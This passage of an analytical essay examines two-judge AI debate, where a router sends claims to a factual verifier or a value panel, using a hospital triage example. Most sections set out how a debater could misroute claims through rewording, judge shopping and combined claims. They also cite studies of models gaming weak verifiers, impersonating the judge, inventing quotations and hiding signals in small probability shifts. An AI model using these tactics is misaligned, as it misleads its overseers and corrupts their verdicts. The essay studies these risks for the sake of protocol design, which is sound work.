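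*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also used a model to sort online posts into fact, value and policy, the categories that debate teachers traditionally use. Each post got one label, based on the claim it was ultimately defending. A policy claim recommends a course of action, so it would count as normative in a two-judge debate. Labelling whole posts is a reasonable way to compare topics of discussion, but it doesn't identify the factual claims within a post. StepFun's labels for whole tasks have the same limitation.

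### Claims from peer reviews

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to a debate, namely reviewers' criticisms of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. One AI model split the reviews into 800 claims, and another tagged 444 as objective and 356 as subjective. A claim counted as objective if the reviewed paper's contents could settle it, for example that a particular experiment was missing. Opinions, recommendations and forward-looking judgments about a paper's novelty or impact counted as subjective.

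In two other labelling runs, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the authors' replies to decide how well each claim was supported. They disagreed on 41.4% of the objective claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones, and a person then settled each disagreement. These figures measure disagreement about whether a reviewer was right, not about whether a claim was objective or subjective. In a two-judge debate, they would correspond to disagreement between judges, not between routers.

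The gap between the two figures is small enough to be chance, but the objective claims were still no easier to judge. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that models may find different passages when they search a long paper for one fact, while vague claims lead both models to similar cautious verdicts. The first part of this explanation doesn't fit the test well, because the models read the authors' replies, not the papers. A correct "empirical" label doesn't guarantee that the claim will be easy for the empirical judge.

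People also checked the automated verdicts on 300 of the claims. The verdicts matched theirs for 90.5% of objective claims and 90.1% of subjective ones. This is good evidence about the verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the tags are accurate.

### When debaters choose the wording

Benchmark sentences come from journalists, reviewers and survey designers, who had no reason to mislead a router. A debater does, and can word the same claim in many ways. If a debater thinks of 20 wordings, and each has an independent 5% chance of receiving the wrong label, the chance that at least one is mislabeled is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because similar wordings would tend to receive the same label, but a debater who could predict the router's mistakes would still succeed far more often than the 5% error rate suggests.

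Small changes in wording affect how people sort claims. In *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, Kaiser and Wang (2020) asked 36 people to rate short texts from 1 (fact) to 6 (opinion), and told them to count a text as opinion if it contained any opinion. People rated "The amazing orchestra included five prize-winning violinists" as more factual than "The orchestra was amazing. It included five prize-winning violinists", even though both contain the same opinion and the same fact. Kaiser and Wang's explanation is that "amazing" sounds like something everyone already accepts when it comes before the noun.

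A debater could do the same with "The safe system ranks 12 in 1,000 patients too low." The number may lead the router to send the sentence to the verifier, which may confirm it without considering whether the system should be called safe.

The choice of verb can also affect whether people see a claim as fact or opinion. In research summarised by MindBlog (2024), people who read that scientists "believe" methane emissions had reached a record saw the matter as more a question of opinion than did people who read that scientists "know" it. Someone who wanted to keep the verifier from checking the hospital's error rate might write that the hospital "believes" the rate is 12 in 1,000.

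Language models can make such changes easily. For one of their methods, Sahitaj and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each sentence in a subjective and an objective style, then used another prompt to choose the version closer to the original. Their example is a sentence about a music producer who "established himself" while working for a company. The objective version keeps only the fact that he worked there. This was a sensible way to test the sentence, but a debater could use the same technique to find a version that a router would misclassify.

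Training can also reward a model for misleading a classifier. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a small language model checks whether another model's claims are objective and verifiable, and the system penalises answers that fail. The model in training could avoid the penalty by making claims that are easier to verify, or claims that only sound easier to verify. The system also rewards it for claims that turn out to be true, which should discourage the second approach. Training debaters only to win would not discourage them from making claims sound verifiable if a misleading label helped them.

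None of these experiments measured a router's accuracy against a debater who was trying to fool it. They show that a claim's wording can change its label, but not how often a capable debater would succeed or how much a router could improve with practice. A useful test would have debaters write the claims and would report the router's accuracy on those claims separately.

### Agreement between labellers

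Labellers who agree on a label may all have made the same mistake.

For example, the 2019 survey's answer key classed "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" as factual. Of the 129 people who labelled all eleven other statements correctly, 122 agreed. Mettler and Mondak now consider the statement borderline, because people can disagree about what counts as "significant". They kept it as factual because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017, which would be hard to call insignificant. In the hospital debate, labellers could be just as united in calling "the system makes significantly fewer mistakes" factual, even though the difference is only 3 patients in 1,000 and people can dispute its importance.

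Adding labellers can make a majority vote less accurate if most of them share a mistake. Only 26% of people correctly labelled the claim about the Earth's age as factual. If the hospital took a majority vote of eleven people chosen at random from a similar population, it would get the right label about 4% of the time. JuryProbe's panels of AI models had the same weakness.

Labellers can also reach agreement by talking. On the German test, agreement fell from 0.70 in 2024 to 0.55 in 2025, and the three labellers then discussed every disputed sentence until they settled on a label. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also lead two people to give way to a more confident third.

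Written rules also raise agreement, whether or not they suit the purpose. If the hospital adopted the competition's approach to quotations, its labellers might all agree that "the chief physician considers the system safe" is a factual claim. The verifier would then confirm that she had said so, and nobody would ask the patients' panel whether the system was safe enough for them.

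## How could a debater win by choosing the judge?

A claim's label matters to a debater only if the two judges would treat it differently. If they would, the debater can improve its chances without improving its argument by getting the claim to the judge more likely to accept it. No known study has measured how much a debater could gain this way. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the gain depends on, and experiments with single judges give some idea of whether AI systems would try to get it.

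### What a label is worth

Let *p*ₑ be the probability that the empirical judge accepts a premise, and *p*ₙ the probability that the normative judge does. If a debater needs the premise and *p*ₑ is greater than *p*ₙ, full control of the label lets the debater raise the probability that the premise is accepted by *p*ₑ − *p*ₙ.

In the hospital debate, suppose the debater arguing for the system (the supporter) says "the system is safe", meaning that 12 mistakes in 1,000 is an acceptable rate. Suppose this is wrong, because a panel that understood the risks and had time to think would allow no more than 5. The claim is about what is acceptable, so the panel should hear it. The panel would probably reject it, but a skilled debater sometimes persuades a panel, so say *p*ₙ = 0.3. The verifier would compare 12 with the nurses' 15 and usually pass the claim, so say *p*ₑ = 0.7. Controlling the label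 then raises the false claim's chance of success by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7.

If the supporter also needs two other premises, each with an independent 80% chance of being accepted, the label raises the chance that all three are accepted from about 19% to 45%.

A debater will rarely have full control. If the router correctly picks the normative judge with probability *q*,

chance of acceptance = *q* × *p*ₙ + (1 − *q*) × *p*ₑ

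With a router that is right 80% of the time, the supporter's chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The supporter gains 8 percentage points from the router's mistakes without doing anything. On other claims, the same router's mistakes would send the supporter to the stricter judge, so random errors may roughly even out over many debates, but not if a debater can influence which errors the router makes.

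### Trying several wordings

Suppose the supporter can submit three wordings of the claim, see where the router sends each one, and then commit to one of them. If the router's errors are independent, the chance that at least one wording goes to the verifier is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The chance of acceptance becomes

0.3 + 0.4 × 0.488 = 0.495

or about 50%, up from 38% with a single wording. The table shows how the figure changes with more attempts and a better router. It can't exceed 70%, the verifier's own rate of acceptance.

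| Wordings tried | Router right 80% of the time | Router right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 36% |
| 10 | 66% | 46% |
| 20 | 70% | 56% |

If the router treated all versions of a claim alike, three attempts would help no more than one. But a debater that had learned from thousands of earlier debates which phrases mislead the router could get close to 70% on its first attempt.

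Sellers of financial assets can gain in a similar way. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a seller who can obtain credit ratings from two agencies and publish only the better one. Each agency's rating is an unbiased estimate of the asset's value, but the better of the two is too high on average. The hospital's reported error rate could be too low for the same reason. Suppose the true rate is 12 in 1,000 and two honest auditors estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2. The lower of their estimates will average about 10.9.

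In the model, sellers have little reason to shop for ratings unless assets are complex enough for the agencies' ratings to differ much. Skreta and Veldkamp add that a seller who intends to shop may want to make the asset more complex, to have a wider range of ratings to choose from. Similarly, a debater could prefer vague words such as "safe" because the router is more likely to label different versions of a vague claim differently.

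The comparison does not hold for very complex assets. Their ratings are so unreliable that buyers mostly ignore them, which gives issuers less reason to pay for another one. A router's label, however, determines which judge hears the claim even when the router is unreliable.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what happens when a system picks its best draft for a particular judge. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them. On ten coding questions, choosing the highest-scoring draft from a larger set made the chosen solution more likely to win the judge's approval but less likely to be correct. On a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting drafts can therefore help when the judge gives correct answers higher scores, and a debater who rewords a claim may just be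 making it clearer. The experiment covered few questions, all with checkable answers, and it selected drafts for a judge's approval, not for whether they would be labeled as factual or value claims.

### How a debater could change the label

A debater could send a value premise to the verifier by presenting it as a measurement. For example, the supporter could replace "the system is safe" with "the system scores 92 out of 100 on the safety index". The verifier can confirm the score, but whoever designed the index had to make a value judgment about how many long waits are as bad as one death. The verifier would approve the arithmetic without the panel having considered that judgment.

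**A debater can present an awkward fact as a matter of values.** If the debater arguing against the system (the opponent) can't refute the evidence that nurses make more mistakes, it can say that "doing better" depends on what people value in a nurse. Suppose the router therefore sends the claim "nurses rank more patients too low than the system does" to the panel. If the verifier would have accepted the claim 95% of the time and the panel accepts it 60% of the time, the opponent has raised its chance of defeating the claim by 35 percentage points without producing any evidence.

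A debater could join a factual claim to a value claim so that both go to the same judge. For example, the supporter could say that the system "ranks only 12 in 1,000 patients too low, which is acceptable". If the router split this sentence, the verifier might accept the number 95% of the time and the panel might accept the value judgment 30% of the time. If those verdicts were independent, both parts would pass about 29% of the time. If the whole sentence goes to a verifier who checks only the number, it passes 95% of the time. The opponent could do the same by attaching a value judgment to an unwelcome fact so that the panel hears both.

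**Exploiting the default for unclear claims.** Sometimes a debater can succeed by making a claim's label doubtful, even without getting the label they want. The table shows what would happen to "the system is safe" under several possible rules for unclear claims, assuming the judges reach their verdicts independently.

| What happens to the claim | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Router labels it normative | 30% |
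| Router labels it empirical | 70% |
| Unclear claims count as unproven | 0% |
| Unclear claims go to both judges, and both must accept | 21% |
| Unclear claims go to both judges, and one is enough | 79% |
| Unclear claims go to the panel | 30% |

If an unclear claim needs only one acceptance, the supporter does better with an unclear label than with the label it wanted, because it gets two chances. If unclear claims count as unproven, the opponent could attack even a well-documented claim, such as "the system is faster", by asking whether a ranking is fast if a patient doesn't understand it. If unclear claims go to the panel, the supporter no longer has a reason to make this label unclear, but the opponent has a reason to make the labels unclear for true factual claims that the panel is likely to doubt.

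People have similar incentives, as when lawyers argue over whether a question is one of fact or of law.

### Credit from a weaker verifier

A debater might discover these methods through training, without anyone describing them to it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when a lenient checker determines their reward. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second model, the verifier, checked which criteria each answer met. The verifier was weaker in some training runs than in others.

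Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to receive credit for. Three stronger models judged the same answers, and a credit counted as incorrect only if all three rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were incorrect.

| Subject | Weaker verifier, start → end of training | Stronger verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
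| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the stronger verifier, the share showed no upward trend. With the weaker one, most of the credit the model was learning to get by the end was undeserved. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

Before this training, the weaker verifier had seemed fairly reliable, wrongly crediting the untrained model's answers on about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. Those figures cover all criteria, not just newly credited ones, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. They still suggest that the hospital shouldn't judge its router or verifier only by its performance on ordinary claims, since debaters will learn to produce unusual ones.

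The mistakes resemble some of the methods a debater could use. In 36% of the cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A joined claim would get past a verifier checking only the number in the same way. In another 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In most of the rest, the answer was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better verifier would therefore be harder to exploit, but debaters could probably still use the same methods.

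Even accurate checking can reward the wrong qualities. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the three capable models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A hospital verifier could also check every number correctly and still help the supporter win, if the supporter has turned the value questions into numbers.

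Mahmoud and colleagues show that training can steer a model towards whatever a lenient checker will credit. It is plausible that a debater with access to both a lenient checker and a strict one would learn to seek out the lenient one, but they didn't test this. They didn't study debate, and their model had no opponent and couldn't choose its checker. They also trained each configuration only once, and the models they used as a reference can make mistakes.

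### Why the label becomes the contested point

A debater can try to persuade the current judge or get the claim sent to a different one. Suppose a much better argument would raise the panel's chance of accepting "the system is safe" from 30% to 40%, while sending the claim to the verifier instead would raise the chance of acceptance to 70%. If both debaters know these figures, they should spend most of their effort arguing over whether the claim is labeled factual or value. If the verifier would accept the claim 95% of the time and the panel only 5%, the debater who wins the dispute over the label would win the premise 95% of the time.

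A debater can win this way even if the judges are unbiased. The verifier and the panel answer different questions about the claim "the system is safe", so debaters can often predict both answers from the judges' instructions.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) offers some evidence that the judge can matter more than the debaters. Four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with a weaker model as the judge. It judged each question many times, with different debaters on each side. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same answer when the debaters argued simultaneously, and 85.9% when they took turns. Coin tosses would produce majorities of about 58% and 61% over the same numbers of verdicts.

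Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role in its decisions. But some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should lie to a client about having extra certifications, had an obviously better answer, and any sensible judge would answer those consistently. If two judges leaned in opposite directions on a claim and each followed its leaning 85% of the time, the label that decides which judge rules on the claim would change a debater's chance of winning by 70 percentage points.

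The same experiment shows that debaters adapt to what they know about a judge. Before some of the debates, a model could choose which side to argue. When it was given a description of a judge who probably disagreed with its own earlier answer, it switched sides much more often than when it was given none. For example, one model favoured doing one's duty over taking revenge, and the researchers described its judge as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models were following instructions to win, so their switching isn't evidence of a hidden motive. In the hospital debate, each side's position is fixed, so a debater that knows a judge is unsympathetic can't switch sides, but it can change its wording or try to get the claim to the other judge.

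Knowing a judge's leanings wouldn't necessarily help the wrong side. If both debaters know them and are equally good at influencing the label, their efforts may cancel out.

### Can an opponent cancel the advantage?

The opponent loses whatever the supporter gains from a label, so the opponent has as much reason to object to a wrong label as the supporter has to seek one.

Suppose either debater can challenge a label at no cost, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes the final decision. If the router sends "the system is safe" to the verifier, the opponent will object. If the router sends it to the panel, the supporter will object. The reviewer therefore decides every label, and the claim reaches the verifier only when the reviewer makes a mistake:

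0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

The supporter's chance of acceptance falls to 34%, from about 50% with three wordings. Neither the router's accuracy nor the number of wordings matters any longer, as long as the wording doesn't affect the reviewer. If the supporter can find a phrase that also misleads the reviewer, the supporter regains the advantage. The debaters would then be competing to persuade the reviewer, and how well that works depends on who reviews labels and by what rules.

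Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study a decision-maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. They find that if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between those people isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant information. Competition can help such a decision-maker when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are in a dispute over a label. But the reviewer can't verify a label the way it could verify an entry in the hospital's records. And if a claim is truly mixed, neither debater is arguing for the correct label.

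Training experiments suggest that an opponent can do a lot to protect a judge, under the right conditions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained them. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue that each solution was wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it.

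In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Limits of 50 to 150 words largely prevented this. One version of the critic's instructions also told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. Debaters with a similar reward would probably challenge correct labels as readily as wrong ones, which is the assumption used in the calculation with the reviewer.

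When Kenton and colleagues made the judge much weaker, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution it was criticising. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again and brought accuracy nearly back to the level achieved by training with the stronger judge. A debater might also win a dispute over a label partly because it spoke last. When debaters took turns in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second in all but one pairing of models.

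In the experiment by Arcadia Alignment, adding a critic also stopped the loss of accuracy on coding questions. Choosing the critic's most effective objections made no further measurable difference, so an ordinary critic may be enough on checkable tasks. Both experiments tested only such tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer, and a reviewer would face this problem with a mixed claim.

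### What accurate statements can still convey

An opponent who can object to false statements and wrong labels may still be unable to counter a misleading selection of true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its version of debate, one debater works through a long computation and reports at each step how likely the next result is. The other debater can challenge any report, and a verifier then checks that step.

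The check has to allow for some error, because everyone estimates probabilities from samples. A debater can use this allowance to signal a fact that isn't under debate, by shifting every report up or down by a small amount Δ depending on that fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the underlying computation would give. But the information the debate reveals about the signaled fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. If the debater halves Δ, it needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information, but a long debate may have that many.

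Their everyday example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict on the bridge is correct, but readers of the debate also form an opinion about who is to blame.

The supporter in the hospital debate could do something similar. When it proves that the system ranks 12 in 1,000 patients too low, it could use only patients who came to no harm as examples. The cases would be real and the error rate correct, so the verifier would have no reason to reject the claim. But if the panel later reads those cases, it may conclude that ranking mistakes are usually harmless and accept the rate. The supporter would then have used a correctly labelled and correctly judged factual claim to influence the panel's decision on a value claim. The same cases could also persuade a router that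 "the system is safe" is just a summary of the records.

As a partial solution, Holland and colleagues propose letting the other debater challenge a consistent lean over many steps as well as an error in a single step. In the hospital debate, the opponent could then object that all ten of the supporter's examples were harmless when only half of the recorded mistakes were. Examining a longer run of steps means the check can detect smaller biases, but it gives the verifier more work. According to the thresholds in the proofs, the run must be longer than 256 steps before the check is guaranteed to catch any of the biases they show to be safe from ordinary challenges.

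These results concern how much a debate reveals, and they don't show that a judge would notice the signal or change a verdict because of it. The paper has no router or second judge. What a debater reveals may also be true and useful, since the bridge's owners might want to know about the maintenance.

### When an honest debater gains

An honest debater can gain from controlling a claim's label, just as a dishonest one can. Take the true claim "the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low". Suppose the verifier would accept it 90% of the time, and the panel, whose members distrust the company that supplied the system, would accept it 50% of the time. If the router is right 80% of the time, the claim has an 82% chance of acceptance. A debater who supported the claim and fully controlled its label could raise that to 90% by choosing the correct label.

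Mislabeling a claim can sometimes lead to a more accurate verdict. Suppose the opponent says, correctly, that patients often wait longer than the hospital's records show because clerks log them late. The claim is empirical, but the verifier can only consult the records and would reject it. If the claim were labeled as a value claim, it would go to the panel, and members who have sat in the waiting room might accept it. Ideally, the hospital would find an empirical judge who can look beyond the records, but a debater can only choose between the existing judges. Choosing a judge therefore doesn't prove that a debater is dishonest.

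An honest debater might prefer the stricter judge. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study owners of ideas or products who need a certifier's endorsement to win over users. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more people, so an owner confident in a product may find the risk worthwhile. In their model, however, owners of more attractive standards tend to choose friendlier certifiers, so choosing a lenient judge isn't necessarily a sign of a weak case.

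If the two-judge protocol's combining rule treats every acceptance alike, the supporter no longer has this reason to choose a strict judge. It gets no extra credit for convincing the panel rather than the verifier, so it should prefer whichever is more likely to accept.

Honest debaters may also have to contest labels in self-defence. Suppose the reviewer is again right 90% of the time, and the opponent challenges the label whenever the router correctly sends the claim about the error rate to the verifier. If the supporter never challenges the router's mistakes, the claim reaches the verifier 72% of the time and has a 79% chance of acceptance. If the supporter does challenge them, those figures rise to 90% and 86%. But under a word limit, arguing about the label leaves the supporter less room to explain the error rate.

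## What can go wrong when the two verdicts are combined?

Even if the router labels every claim correctly, the hospital can make a bad decision when it combines the judges' rulings. Theorists of group judgment have proved that separate rulings can together imply a decision that every judge opposes. In one small experiment, AI judges that could consult a fact-checker a few times picked the wrong side more often than judges that couldn't.

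### Specialists on separate premises

The two-judge protocol closely resembles what List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calls a "distributed premise-based procedure". Each premise goes to a group of specialists, who decide it by majority vote, and the conclusion follows from their verdicts. List's example is a committee reporting on air pollution in a city. Some members evaluate measurements to judge whether the average level of small particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre. Others use their knowledge of human physiology to judge whether such a level would significantly raise residents' risk of respiratory disease. If both groups say yes, the committee reports that the risk is higher.

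Dividing the work may make specialists more accurate on the premise they study, but fewer people vote on each premise, so individual mistakes are less likely to cancel out. List calculates how accurate each specialist must become for the division to be worthwhile. The table assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy before specialising | Needed with 2 premises, 50 people | Needed with 3 premises, 51 people | Needed with 4 premises, 52 people |
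|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

With two premises and 50 people who are each right 60% of the time, splitting the group into two specialist panels of 25, one for each premise, gives better results once specialising raises each member's accuracy above about 64%. If the whole group judged both premises, with a coin toss to break ties, it would be right on a single premise about 92% of the time and on both about 85% of the time. The two panels would both be right only 72% of the time if specialising didn't improve their members' accuracy, but 97% of the time if it raised that accuracy to 70%.

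Even good panels can produce a poor decision when the conclusion requires many premises to hold. List points out that if *k* premises are all true and a person judges each correctly with probability *r*, that person will accept all of them with probability only *r*ᵏ. The same applies to a series of verdicts. Suppose the hospital will adopt the AI system only if the judges accept four premises: two about error rates and speed, one about what rate is acceptable, and the linking premise. If each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being right and all four premises are true, the hospital adopts the system 66% of the time. If exactly one premise is false, it wrongly adopts the system about 7% of the time. The combining rule therefore favours the nurses, even though neither judge is biased towards them.

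### When specialists share mistakes

It is a strong assumption that the specialists' mistakes are independent, especially if the specialists are AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, the models' majority verdict matched the majority verdict of 100 human annotators 72.0% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

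Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

At that correlation, 50 similar models would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes, and 25 would be equivalent to about 2.4. The hospital would therefore lose very little by splitting the 50 into two panels of 25, and even a small gain from specialising could make the split worthwhile. The same correlation means that using so many models would have little benefit.

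A mixture of models can help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses, but all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority verdicts rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three leading models from different companies did better without the others, at 93.3%. They caution that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

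### Choosing the premises and the specialists

List warns that the outcome can depend on which claims the group treats as premises, even if nobody changes their mind. In his example, three people hold these views about pollution:

| | Pollution is above the limit | If it is, the risk is higher | The risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | True | True | True |
| Person 2 | True | False | False |
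| Person 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each person is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. If the committee votes on the first two claims and derives the third, it reports a higher risk. If it votes on the first and third, it reports that pollution is above the limit but doesn't raise the risk. If it votes on the second and third, it reports that pollution is below the limit.

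The committee's verdict also depends on which specialists are chosen. If Person 1 rules on the pollution level and Person 2 rules on its effect, the committee finds no higher risk. If Person 2 rules on the level and Person 3 rules on the effect, it finds a higher risk, even though both think there is no higher risk.

Whoever writes the hospital's list of premises faces a similar choice. Under one version of the linking premise, the hospital should adopt the system if it makes fewer mistakes than the nurses overall. Under another, the system must make fewer mistakes in every age group. The system makes fewer mistakes overall but more among patients aged 75 or older, so the supporter wins under the first version and the opponent wins under the second. A router could label both versions correctly, and the panel might find either reasonable if it saw only that one, so the panel should see both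 before it chooses.

List's example also has a logical gap, which he acknowledges in a note. If pollution is below the limit, residents might still have a higher risk for some other reason, so rejecting a premise doesn't always justify rejecting the conclusion. Similarly, a hospital that learns its system is slower than the nurses might still have a good reason to adopt it. The combining rule has to specify whether the listed premises are the only grounds for adoption.

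### A decision that every judge opposes

Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that the conflict between specialists' rulings and their shared opinion is not limited to one example. They describe a committee in which half the members are experts on the level of carbon dioxide emissions and half on the effects of those emissions. Each half has the right to decide the premise in its own field.

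| | Emissions are above a critical threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the level | True | False | False |
| Experts on the effect | False | True | False |

The experts on emission levels establish that emissions are above the threshold, and the experts on the effects of emissions establish that exceeding the threshold would cause global warming. The committee should therefore conclude that there will be global warming, but all its members reject that conclusion.

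The same pattern can occur at the hospital if the empirical judge is a group of statisticians. They accept the evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes, but privately think the hospital owes its patients a human decision. The patients' panel would accept a system that made fewer mistakes, but distrusts the company's figures.

| | The system makes fewer mistakes than the nurses | If it does, the hospital should adopt it | The hospital should adopt it |
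|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians | True | False | False |
| Patients' panel | False | True | False |
| Result of the protocol | True | True | True |

The router has made no mistake, and each judge has ruled only on its own premise. The hospital adopts the system although every statistician and every panel member thinks it shouldn't.

Dietrich and List prove that no way of combining judgments can rule out this conflict when the propositions are suitably connected. Their version for groups concerns any rule that meets four conditions:

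- It works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's judgments are consistent and cover every proposition.
- At least two groups with no members in common can each decide at least one proposition. This only has to hold when the members of the group agree among themselves.
- Whenever everyone accepts a proposition, the rule accepts it.
- The rule never produces verdicts that contradict each other.

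Two propositions are connected if some set of other propositions on the list is consistent with either one alone but not with both. Either proposition can be replaced by its denial in this test. In the hospital example, "the system makes fewer mistakes" and "the hospital should not adopt it" are consistent with each other, and the linking premise is consistent with each of them alone, but all three together are inconsistent. If every pair of propositions on the list is connected, no rule can meet all four conditions.

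The proof generalises the hospital case. Suppose the first group decides a proposition *p* and the second decides a proposition *q*. Because *p* and *q* are connected, some set *Y* of propositions is consistent with each of them but not with both together. (The argument is the same if the denial of *p* or *q* is needed.) Now let everyone in the first group accept *p* and *Y*, and everyone in the second group accept *q* and *Y*. Anyone else may accept *Y* with either *p* or *q*. Each person is consistent, but the rule must accept *p* and *q* because the two groups have the right to decide them, and *Y* because everyone accepts it. Its verdicts are therefore inconsistent.

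The two-judge protocol avoids contradiction by giving up the third condition. Nobody votes on whether to adopt the system, so the judges' shared opposition has no effect. This makes the protocol workable, but the hospital may find it hard to defend a decision that both of its judges would publicly reject.

The judges may also vote strategically to get the overall result they want. A statistician who wants to keep the nurses can say that the evidence is too weak, and the conjunction of premises will fail. A panel member who also wants to keep them, and expects the statisticians to accept the error rate, can reject the linking premise. List notes that deciding by premises is, in some important respects, easier to manipulate than voting on the conclusion. Hiding the overall question from the statisticians would make manipulation harder, but the panel has to see it to judge the linking premise.

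### How the judges could avoid the conflict

Dietrich and List identify three situations in which a rule can respect both the specialists' rights and any unanimous opinion.

The simplest way to avoid the paradox is for even one person to adopt the specialists' verdicts on all the premises that others have the right to decide. They prove this for rights held by individuals and say it can be extended to groups. At the hospital, the panel could see the statisticians' finding before it votes. Members who accept that the system makes fewer mistakes, and who still accept the linking premise, will agree that the hospital should adopt it. Others may discover that they had accepted the premise only because they thought the system would never meet the standard. They could then reject the premise, and the hospital would keep its nurses. Either result is consistent. However, the panel would know which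 side had won the factual argument before deciding the value question, an influence that the division of judging is partly meant to prevent.

Abstention also works if one person holds no opinion that could conflict with the rulings others are entitled to make. A statistician would have to leave the adoption decision open as well as stay silent about the linking premise, because accepting the error rate while opposing adoption already rules out the premise. A mechanical verifier meets this condition automatically, since it checks the hospital's records and has no opinion about adoption. Opposition then can't be unanimous. But the panel might still oppose adoption because it disbelieves the verifier, in which case the hospital would overrule the only judges with an opinion about the decision.

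Finally, the conflict can't arise if the specialists' premises are unconnected. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own desert island and decide only what happens there. In a two-judge debate, the premises are rarely unconnected, since the debaters list them because they jointly bear on one decision.

A hospital that found none of these options acceptable could make the judges' rights conditional, which Dietrich and List also discuss. It would follow the rulings on the premises unless all the judges opposed the resulting decision, in which case it would send the case back. This would protect the hospital from the most embarrassing outcomes, but it would also let statisticians' views about values back into the decision.

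### Is it wrong to overrule everyone?

Unanimous opposition isn't always good evidence against a decision. The panel opposes the system because of a factual belief that the statisticians are better placed to judge, and the statisticians oppose it because of a value judgment that isn't theirs to make. Dietrich and List say that, for factual questions, whether to respect experts or unanimity depends on which is more likely to lead to the truth. They leave open which one that is, because it depends on how competent people are inside and outside their own field.

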